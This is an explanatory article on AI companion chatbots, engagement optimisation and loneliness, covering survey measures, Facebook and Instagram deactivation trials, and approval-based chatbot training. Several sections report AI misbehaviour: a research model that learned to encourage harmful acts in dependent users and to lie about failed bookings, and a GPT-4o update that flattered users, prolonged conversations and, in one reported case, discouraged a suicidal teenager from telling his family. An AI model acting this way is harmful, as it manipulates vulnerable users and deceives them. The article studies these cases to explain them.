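# AI companions, engagement-optimised systems and loneliness

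## Loneliness, companion chatbots and optimisation for engagement

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some are marketed for that purpose, and well-known examples include Replika and Character.AI. Many people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way, though their makers built them mainly for writing, coding and finding information. Researchers disagree about whether AI companionship makes people more or less lonely, and some writers argue that widespread isolation threatens national security as well as public health. To follow the dispute, it helps to know how researchers define loneliness, how many people use chatbots for companionship, and what the makers of these systems are trying to maximise.

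### Measuring loneliness and isolation

*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), from the World Health Organization (WHO), defines loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the connections people want and those they have, and social isolation as an objective lack of connections. Someone who lives alone and rarely sees anyone is isolated even if this suits them, and people can be lonely despite having a family and a crowded office.

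Loneliness and isolation often occur separately. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were lonely or isolated, only around 9% of whom were both. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, compared older Americans' loneliness with outward signs of isolation, such as being unmarried or living alone. Each sign was associated with greater loneliness, but none accounted for more than 5% of the variation. A chatbot could therefore change either loneliness or isolation without changing the other.

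The standard questionnaire for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its 1980 revision has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "No one really knows me well". Respondents mark how often each is true of them, from never (1 point) to often (4). Ten statements describe good relations, such as "There are people I can turn to", so researchers reverse the points for those before adding up the total. Totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness.

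The 20-statement scale is too long for a telephone interview, so Hughes and colleagues cut it to three questions, which ask how often people feel that they lack companionship, are left out, or are isolated from others. The answers are "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3), which gives a total between 3 and 9. The cutoff for loneliness is a convention. Georgetown University's *Loneliness*, a guide to survey measures, counts people who score 6 or more as lonely. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian study, uses a cutoff of 5. A person who answers "some of the time" twice and "hardly ever" once therefore counts as lonely under the Canadian cutoff but not under Georgetown's, and for this reason percentages from different surveys can rarely be compared directly.

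Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* that the long scale mixes the feeling of loneliness with people's assessment of their social network, while the three questions capture only the feeling. In their view, researchers should not treat the two as long and short forms of one instrument. Britain's Office for National Statistics has accepted that the three questions should not be called a UCLA scale, and in August 2025 it attached a correction to its *Recommended national indicators of loneliness* (2018), which had used that name. Chatbot research faces a further difficulty, because a user who counts the chatbot as companionship may stop reporting that they "lack companionship" although nothing has changed in their dealings with other people.

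Measuring isolation requires counting social contacts. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* describes the short Lubben Social Network Scale, which has three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how often the respondent meets them, how many they could ask for help, and how many they could talk to about private matters. Each answer scores 0 to 5 points. A total below 12 out of 30 counts as isolation and means that the respondent has, on average, fewer than two people available for each of these things.

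### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Studies score loneliness on different scales, such as 3 to 9 or 20 to 80, so researchers convert the results into standard deviations (SDs) to compare them. An SD measures how widely scores spread around their average. Among the 2,182 older Americans who answered the three questions for Hughes and colleagues, the average was 3.89 and the SD was 1.34.

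Suppose a trial gave half of such a group a chatbot, and after a month the chatbot users averaged 3.62 while the others stayed at 3.89. Dividing the difference of 0.27 points by the standard deviation of 1.34 gives an effect of 0.2 SD, which psychologists conventionally call small. The same difference would appear if 27 in every 100 chatbot users moved a single answer down one step, say from "some of the time" to "hardly ever", and the other 73 did not change.

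Trials in the general population seldom find large reductions in loneliness because most people already score near the minimum of 3. If every respondent in that sample had dropped to the minimum, the average would have fallen by 0.89 points, or about 0.66 SD. Lonely volunteers start with higher scores, which can fall further, so results from one kind of sample do not apply to the other.

### How common loneliness is, and what it does to health

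About one person in six worldwide is lonely, the WHO Commission on Social Connection reported in June 2025. The estimate covers 2014 to 2023 (WHO, *From loneliness to social connection*, 2025), so it mostly predates ChatGPT. Between 17% and 21% of people aged 13 to 29 reported loneliness, with the highest rates among teenagers. The share was about 24% in low-income countries, compared with 11% in high-income ones. Data on isolation are more limited, but WHO estimates that it affects up to a third of older adults and a quarter of adolescents.

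Whether loneliness is rising is disputed. Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General and later co-chair of the WHO commission, titled his 2023 report *Our Epidemic of Loneliness and Isolation*. The case for a rise relies heavily on data about friendship. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* reports that between 1990 and 2021, the share of American adults with ten or more close friends fell from 33% to 13%, while the share with none rose from 3% to 12%. These figures show that social networks shrank, but not that more people feel lonely, since the two are only loosely related. The title of a 2026 review of research on American men, *Loneliness without an epidemic*, expresses the opposite view. WHO's one-in-six figure is an average over a decade, so it doesn't show whether loneliness has increased.

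Murthy also popularised the comparison with tobacco, warning that being socially disconnected affects mortality about as much as smoking up to 15 cigarettes a day. According to The Conversation's *Is loneliness really as damaging to your health as smoking 15 cigarettes*, the figure goes back to a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies). That meta-analysis, *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010), combined 148 studies with some 300,000 participants, followed for seven and a half years on average. It concluded that social relationships influence the risk of death as much as smoking does.

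Two things weaken the slogan equating loneliness with smoking. The 2010 analysis covered social relationships in general, and the feeling of loneliness is only one part of those. The equivalence also came from comparing that review's result with those of other reviews, which studied different people using different methods. Batty, Zaninotto and colleagues (2021), in *Are a lack of social relationships and cigarette smoking really equally powerful*, were the first to compare the risks within the same people, using two large British cohorts.

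Later work also links isolation and loneliness to a higher risk of death, but the increase is smaller. *Public health nurses for case finding, assessment and referral* summarises a further meta-analysis by Holt-Lunstad's group, which pooled 70 studies and found the risk 29% higher for isolated people and 26% higher for lonely people. *Loneliness without an epidemic* reports that Wang and colleagues pooled 90 studies in 2023 and found increases of 32% for isolation but only 14% for loneliness. Results also vary considerably from place to place. For isolated older adults, *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* gives an average increase of 35%, but a new study could be expected to find anything from a slightly lower risk to nearly double the risk.

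Some of the association between loneliness and death must arise because illness makes people lonely, since sick people go out less. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* matched patients who had a recorded diagnosis of loneliness with similar patients who had none. In the first year, 4.4% of the lonely patients died, against 3.0% of the others, a rate about 52% higher. Over five years the excess shrank to 29% (11.3% against 9.7%). One would expect such a decline if some of the lonely patients were already seriously ill when they were diagnosed as lonely. WHO attributes 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the assumption that loneliness causes the deaths.

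Wang's figures suggest that isolation carries more of the health risk than loneliness does. If so, an AI companion might relieve a user's loneliness but leave them just as isolated, and much of the risk to their health would remain.

### Who uses chatbots for company

*AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS), defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction, and a general-purpose chatbot as one meant for a broad range of tasks. It concludes that the distinction is of little use for policy because both types share the same underlying technology and many design features.

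Usage supports that conclusion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 2,028 British adults. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants accounted for 68% of this use and systems designed for companionship for 5%, even though companion apps are large businesses (Character.AI alone has had more than 50 million downloads).

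Many of these users were not looking for a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support tends to grow out of ordinary tasks, much as friendships grow out of working together. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic reply. Only about 3% of exchanges with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, according to the companies' own figures, but around a quarter of American users have sought it at some time.

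Surveys of the whole American adult population give lower numbers. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which found that about half use chatbots. One adult in ten uses them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). These shares are 20% and 7% among adults under 30, and 2% and 1% among those over 65 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among teenagers, Pew found that 12% use AI for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026).

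The gap between Britain's 33% and America's 10% is probably due more to differences in method than to differences between the two populations. The British survey combined three kinds of use in one question, while Pew asked about each separately. The British respondents had also signed up for an experiment that involved talking to an AI, so people who dislike chatbots had reason not to take part, even though the sample matched the census on age and background. Pew's 10% of all adults is equivalent to about a fifth of chatbot users, not far from the quarter that Shi and colleagues cite.

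The most detailed data come from France. Hoibian (2026), in *L’IA émotionnelle, un ami qui vous veut du bien ?*, reports a survey of 3,000 people by CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions. Among respondents under 40, 23% used an AI as a psychological support, a friend or a lover. Of those with an AI friend, 39% said the relationship mattered a great deal to them, as did 54% of those with an AI lover. Of all the users, 40% felt lonely always or often, compared with 18% of everyone else.

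Yet they were not isolated. Hoibian found that they saw family and friends in person more often than average, and that people with an AI lover were no more likely than others to be single or to live alone. However, they reported more tension and quarrelling with those close to them. A policy that looked for at-risk users by counting social contacts would miss most of them.

Public opinion of chatbots is more negative than users' accounts of their own experience. In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 39% of American adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help (*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026). Adults under 30, the age group that uses chatbots most for emotional support, were the most pessimistic, with 49% saying they do more to hurt and 23% saying they do more to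 help. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own relationships, the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt. Neither survey can show how chatbots actually affect people, since respondents may misjudge the effects on others and on themselves.

### Engagement optimisation

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system to increase how long, how often or how eagerly people use it. A company chooses something it can count, such as minutes per day, messages sent or return visits, then tries variations of the product and keeps those that raise the count. On a social network, the variations might change which posts appear first. In a chatbot, they can change how warmly it replies, whether it claims to have feelings, whether it ends with a question that invites another message, and how it responds to a goodbye. Developers may get a similar result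 without measuring time if they train a model on users' approval of its replies, which tends to reward flattery. Kirk and colleagues see a mismatch between this approval, which comes from brief exchanges, and the months over which people then use the product.

High engagement alone is not evidence of harm. Brookings reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of 93 minutes a day with its chatbots in 2024, which could reflect either an absorbing hobby or a compulsion. JCOTS lists the features that worry researchers most, including sycophancy (the tendency to agree with and flatter the user), human-like presentation, and techniques that prolong a conversation or make it hard to leave. It also acknowledges that little evidence yet shows that any of these features causes harm across a whole population.

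### Four hypotheses about chatbots and loneliness

According to the displacement hypothesis, people give chatbots time and confidences that they would otherwise have given to other people. In Shi and colleagues' account of the mechanism, telling a friend about a bad day brings comfort, but it is also how friendships form and deepen. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour, and each good experience makes the user more likely to choose it next time. The user then invests less in friends and gets less practice at the give and take that friendship requires. If this is right, people who take up a chatbot should spend less time with others, and their loneliness should grow over months even if each conversation is pleasant. The French users' active social lives count somewhat against the hypothesis, but they were surveyed only once and may previously have seen even more of their friends.

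According to the relief hypothesis, a chatbot eases loneliness directly by giving lonely people some of the feeling of being heard that they lack. Hoibian's respondents valued being able to say anything without judgement. The hypothesis predicts lower loneliness scores after use, and the main question is how long they stay low. If the effect wore off within an hour, the chatbot would help on a bad night but would not treat the cause. Relief and displacement can also occur in the same person, who feels better each evening but has fewer friends by the end of the year.

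A more hopeful idea is that chatbots give people practice for human contact. A shy person might rehearse a difficult conversation, or get used to talking about feelings without worrying about a clumsy sentence, and then do better with people. If this is right, chatbot use should increase human contact rather than displace it. One objection is that an agreeable chatbot gives poor practice in handling disagreement. Hoibian asks what will become of couples, and of the ability to compromise, when people are used to a conversation partner that is always available and never contradicts them.

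The last possible explanation is selection, meaning that lonely people choose chatbots, which may not affect their loneliness. Selection or displacement alone would produce CRÉDOC's gap between 40% and 18%. Relief is also compatible with the gap if users were even lonelier before they started. Comparing users with non-users at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Following the same people over time helps only in part, because a divorce or a move to a new city can increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

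Random assignment removes the problem because chance decides who uses the technology, which spreads lonely people evenly between the groups. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, which shows what happens to new users over the days or weeks of a trial. To study people whose habits took years to form, they can run a deactivation experiment, in which they pay a random selection of existing users to stop for a time and compare them with users who carry on.

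## Facebook and Instagram: experiments that paid people to log off

Psychologists and economists were running deactivation experiments on social media years before ChatGPT appeared. Facebook and Instagram are a useful comparison for AI companions because Meta ranks posts on both to hold users' attention, and because the largest trial enrolled more than 35,000 people. That trial measured quite precisely how a few weeks away affected mood. There is less evidence on loneliness, and the studies contradict each other.

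### How a ranked feed works

A ranked feed starts with the posts that a computer predicts will engage the user, while an unranked feed starts with the newest. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from friends, pages the user follows and strangers. A statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to click on or like each post, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight chosen by the company's engineers, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals.

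The invented example below gives 1 point for a click that is certain to happen, 2 points for a like that is certain to happen, and 0.1 points for each expected second of viewing.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a like | Expected viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's cooking video | 10% | 10% | 25 seconds | 0.1 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 2.8 |
| Argument about an election | 40% | 5% | 12 seconds | 0.4 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.7 |
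| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 30% | 4 seconds | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.2 |

The friend's photo comes last, although the user is more likely to like it than either of the other posts. If the engineers cut the value of each second of viewing to 0.01 points, the scores become 0.55 for the video, 0.62 for the argument and 0.84 for the photo, and the order reverses. Real systems make many more predictions, but their weights also help determine how much of the feed comes from friends. A score like this doesn't include whether the user feels less lonely afterwards.

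### Recruitment, payment and the control group

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had American users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They recruited participants through advertisements that reached 1.9 million people. Their experiment compared 580 people assigned to deactivate with 1,081 controls, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of Facebook and self-control.

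Two of the lead researchers then repeated the experiment on a far larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, in a partnership between academics and Meta. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. People who clicked were asked what weekly payment they would accept to deactivate, and those willing to do it for $25 could join. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform.

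The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks. The other 73% formed the control group and received $25 to stay off for the first week only. Paying the control group to log off as well meant that everyone went through the same procedure and knew they were in a deactivation study. Otherwise, people who had logged off might have reported feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it, and people who were offered nothing might have dropped out. The drawback is that the experiment measures only the effect of the five additional weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later used a one-day version of this control in a trial that blocked AI assistants.

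Meta deactivated the accounts itself and could see who came back. During those five weeks, about 90% of the control group used the platform on any given day, compared with 15–20% of the deactivation group. Participants who gave up the feed could still talk privately on Messenger and WhatsApp, which probably limited any effect on loneliness in either direction.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. The researchers weighted the results to match the platforms' users on characteristics such as race, education and party, but weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who would never leave for $25 a week. Those people may be the most attached to the platform, and critics of engagement optimisation worry about them most.

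### Where the time went

If social media displaces human contact, people who log off should see more of their friends. The 2018 experiment supports this. Allcott and colleagues found that people who deactivated Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

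Those findings on time came from participants' own reports, and they differ from the usable phone tracking data that between a quarter and 30% of participants provided in 2020. Facebook deactivation cut use of the Facebook app by 37 minutes a day but total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Instagram deactivation freed 20 minutes a day, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant fall in total app use. Participants spent a few more minutes on each of several other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter.

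People may overestimate how much they do offline when they give up an app. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because Americans had fewer chances to meet in autumn 2020. The tracking data give little support to the idea that time taken from a feed automatically goes to friends. They also cannot show how Facebook users spent the 9 minutes they did gain.

### Effects on mood

In the 2018 experiment, deactivation improved subjective well-being, which covers how people feel and how they judge their lives. In the 2020 surveys, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Deactivating Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they adjusted for testing many outcomes.

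Both effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8 people in every 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of deactivating Facebook was about 22% as large and that of deactivating Instagram about 15%. The effects may be larger in some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the subgroup results need confirmation.

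Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials with 1,491 participants in total and found that cutting down reduced depression symptoms by 0.25 SD, even after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The comparable figure for Facebook deactivation in 2020 was 0.039 SD. Part of the gap may arise because people who give up one platform can move to another, whereas those who limit all social media have fewer substitutes. But small trials also produce less reliable estimates, and most lack a control group that went through the same procedure.

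### Effects on loneliness

None of the three mood questions in the 2020 experiment was about loneliness, so the largest trial cannot show whether leaving Facebook or Instagram makes people less lonely. *Exploring the relationship between social media use and loneliness*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found that loneliness correlated weakly with social media use overall (0.16) and even more weakly with time spent (0.07). Hours of use therefore account for about half a percent of the variation in loneliness. The correlation was higher for "problematic" use (0.29), which suggests that a person's relationship with the app matters more than the number of hours. These correlations may be misleading, because when Allcott's team applied standard non-experimental methods to their own 2020 data, the estimated effects were sometimes in the opposite direction to the experiment's.

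Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known trial to measure loneliness, reported in *No More FOMO*. They monitored 143 students at the University of Pennsylvania for a week, then randomly assigned some to limit Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes a day each and others to carry on as usual. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that the participants were mostly women and earned course credit. After three weeks, the students with limits scored lower on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Their anxiety and self-acceptance barely changed.

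Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her student co-authors tried four times to replicate this and failed each time. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes the attempts. The first three studies recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day, and asked some of them to keep to about 30 minutes. Those with limits ended up no less lonely than the others and no better off on any other measure. However, of the 346 people with a time limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes for even one week. In the fourth study, of 229 people, the team raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of participants did not meet the target on even one day.

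Howard's results are therefore good evidence that telling young people to cut down does little, but they don't show much about what would happen if young people did cut down. Participants in the 2020 experiment avoided the platforms far more reliably, probably because they had $150 to lose and Meta was checking that they stayed off.

In another three-week trial, though, loneliness fell among distressed young people asked to limit social media to an hour a day, and hardly changed in the control group, according to PsyPost. Distressed people may have more reason to stick to a limit, and their loneliness has more room to fall. But the evidence on who gains most is inconsistent. In the 2018 experiment, deactivating Facebook helped people more if they had felt worse beforehand, while the much larger 2020 experiment found no significant difference.

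*Digital bridges to social connection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled five trials of reduced social media use among young people. It searched only for studies from 2022 onward, so it missed Hunt's. On average, loneliness fell by 0.24 SD, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.50 to a rise of 0.02, which is compatible with a moderate benefit or none. Results varied between trials by more than chance would explain. Two trials measured how connected people felt and found no effect, and the only trial that followed participants for three months found no lasting change.

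In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by US school districts, they reported less loneliness, depression, anxiety and social comparison (Carrier Management, 2025). The school districts allege that Meta then ended the project without publishing the findings and blamed them on the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff member insisted that they were valid.

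According to Fast Company, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". The objection has some force. Participants know whether they have logged off, and someone who has read for years that Facebook is bad for them may feel better, or say so, simply because they expect to. The same problem affects Hunt's trial and most of the others. Having the control group also log off, but for a shorter time, reduces the problem, but the largest trial with that design did not measure loneliness.

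### Separating the ranking from the product

Even a perfect deactivation trial could not isolate the effect of ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed along with birthday reminders, event invitations, hobby groups and family photos. If the ranking made people lonelier and the invitations made them less lonely, the two effects could cancel out.

The 2020 participants replaced most of their Facebook time with other apps, several of which also rank content for engagement. The experiment therefore compared one set of engagement-optimised products with another, so a harm common to all of them would barely show up in the result.

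A direct test would leave people's accounts open and change only the order of the posts, for instance to newest first. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied feed algorithms as part of the same research project as the 2020 experiment, but they examined political attitudes and behaviour during the campaign. Browser extensions can remove the news feed or hide the number of likes without changing the rest of Facebook. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* examined such changes as an aid to self-control, rather than their effect on loneliness.

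Some evidence suggests that a social network can do harm without a ranked feed. Facebook opened to American colleges gradually in 2004 and 2005, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could compare colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet have it. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD where Facebook arrived, according to Allcott and colleagues' summary. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so ranking cannot have been the cause. The finding concerns mental health in general, and the site was very different then, but it is a reason not to attribute every harm from social media to the algorithm.

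### When everyone logs off

The college study also differs from the deactivation trials in scale. Whole campuses gained Facebook at once, whereas in a deactivation trial one person leaves and nearly all their friends stay. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that this makes the trials a poor test of the claim that social media damaged a generation of teenagers. Critics of that claim cite the small effects of quitting, but Felton replies that social media can harm people who don't use it, for example if classmates arrange their social lives there and leave out anyone who is absent. A student who quits alone may miss parties that would be organised some other way if the whole school quit.

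If that is right, individual trials understate what people would gain from leaving together. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) offers some support. People would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up, and Sunstein concludes that many use it only because others do and would be better off if everyone used it less. But individual trials could also overstate the gain. People whose friends live far away might lose contact altogether if the whole network shut down, and no trial of individual users would detect that loss.

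Felton identifies two further differences. The trials study quitting, usually after years of use, whereas the public argument is about the effects of joining. A teenager who has learned to compare herself constantly with others may not unlearn the habit in three weeks. The trials also last only weeks, and the effects of quitting might grow over several years or fade as the novelty wears off.

These gaps don't show that the large effects exist. Haidt and Rausch, who believe such effects do exist, note in the World Happiness Report (2026) that teenagers' loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. They accept that present-day experiments alone cannot settle what drove such trends. Many other things changed in those years, and because loneliness rose in nearly every country, there are few places to use as a comparison.

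Felton recommends randomising whole groups, such as schools, and suggests that the method could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. The effects on other people might differ with AI. Someone who gives up a chatbot doesn't miss invitations, but their friends may still be taking their troubles to one. A trial that randomises individuals would not capture how this affects the person who quit.

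## GPT-4o: a chatbot trained on users' approval

Facebook's ranking system only chooses among posts that people have written, but a chatbot composes its own replies, so training it on users' reactions changes what it writes. OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way. The model was ChatGPT's default from May 2024 until August 2025, and in April 2025 an update made it so flattering that the company withdrew the new version within days. OpenAI's explanation and later newspaper investigations describe how the company used users' approval in training.

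### From a thumbs-up to a trained reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a chatbot. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate ideal replies written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores each one, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

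The score, called the reward, combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted sum, like the score that orders posts in a ranked feed:

reward = (weight on quality × quality score) + (weight on approval × approval score)

The quality score might come from expert graders. The approval score might come from a reward model, a second AI system trained on past ratings to predict how users will react. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money. One reply points out a mistake in the costs, and another calls the plan brilliant. The scores below for these replies are invented.

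| Reply | Quality | Approval | Reward if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 | Reward if the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 | 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 | 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 |

Praise scores higher once approval carries more than two-thirds of the weight. Over many such prompts, the model learns a general habit of praising people, even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot, and applies it to questions that never came up in training.

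Engineers can train a model for engagement in the same way by replacing the approval score with a prediction of whether the user will send another message or come back the next day. A company can also select for engagement after training by testing several versions of a model on users and releasing the one they return to most.

### Chai Research: rewarding replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and it openly optimised them for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models on 50 million partial conversations from the app. They labelled the replies automatically, counting a reply as engaging in one scheme if the user kept writing after it, and in another unless the user pressed the button for a different reply.

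Once a reward model had learned to predict these labels, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message and the app showed the one with the highest score. The team did not retrain the chatbot on the scores, so any effect came from choosing among replies it could already produce. In a 30-day test, separate groups of new users received either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to the plain chatbot.

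| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues reported only the relative changes. If 10 in every 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean about 13 in every 100.

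Lengthening conversations and getting users to return more often turned out to be partly separate goals. Selecting replies that users would not reject hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as selecting replies that would keep them talking. Selecting for approval, with a reward model trained to predict top ratings of four stars, had no clear effect on conversation length. A company can therefore do a great deal to bring users back without trying to increase the time they spend.

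Chai's experiment did not measure loneliness or well-being, and people may have returned because they enjoyed the stories more. The chatbot was also primitive by current standards.

### Training on users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what approval training might do to people who are easily influenced. Language models played the users, partly because an experiment on real people would have raised ethical problems. These simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to another model, Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

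In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward this encouragement. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and advise everyone else properly, because this earned the highest total reward. It still learned to do so when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

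Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this model and the original. Safety training didn't help much, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, it learned to talk customers out of the trip instead when trained on the filtered data.

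Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users, so the experiment cannot show how often approval training harms users of commercial products. But it shows that such training can harm a small group while average ratings look excellent. This matters for loneliness because dependence on the chatbot was one of the cues that identified susceptible users.

### The April 2025 update

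OpenAI began training GPT-4o on users' choices before releasing it. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred, according to a Wall Street Journal story reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

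*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the April update from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and tried the best few on a sample of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

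Users began complaining at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

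OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example above, this would correspond to moving from the first pair of weights towards the second.

OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. The trial on real users was a poor substitute because it mainly recorded whether people liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure.

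The rollback did not solve the problem. OpenAI returned to its March version, which had valuable gains in mathematics, science and coding, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT about suicide. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

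Other users credit the same model with helping them. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that GPT-4o talked him out of suicide one night that April and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents (To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a copy of the Journal's story). Cases like these show that a chatbot can push someone away from their family or back towards it, but not which is more common or what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. OpenAI and some outside experts make the same point about the crises.

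### Time spent, return visits and approval

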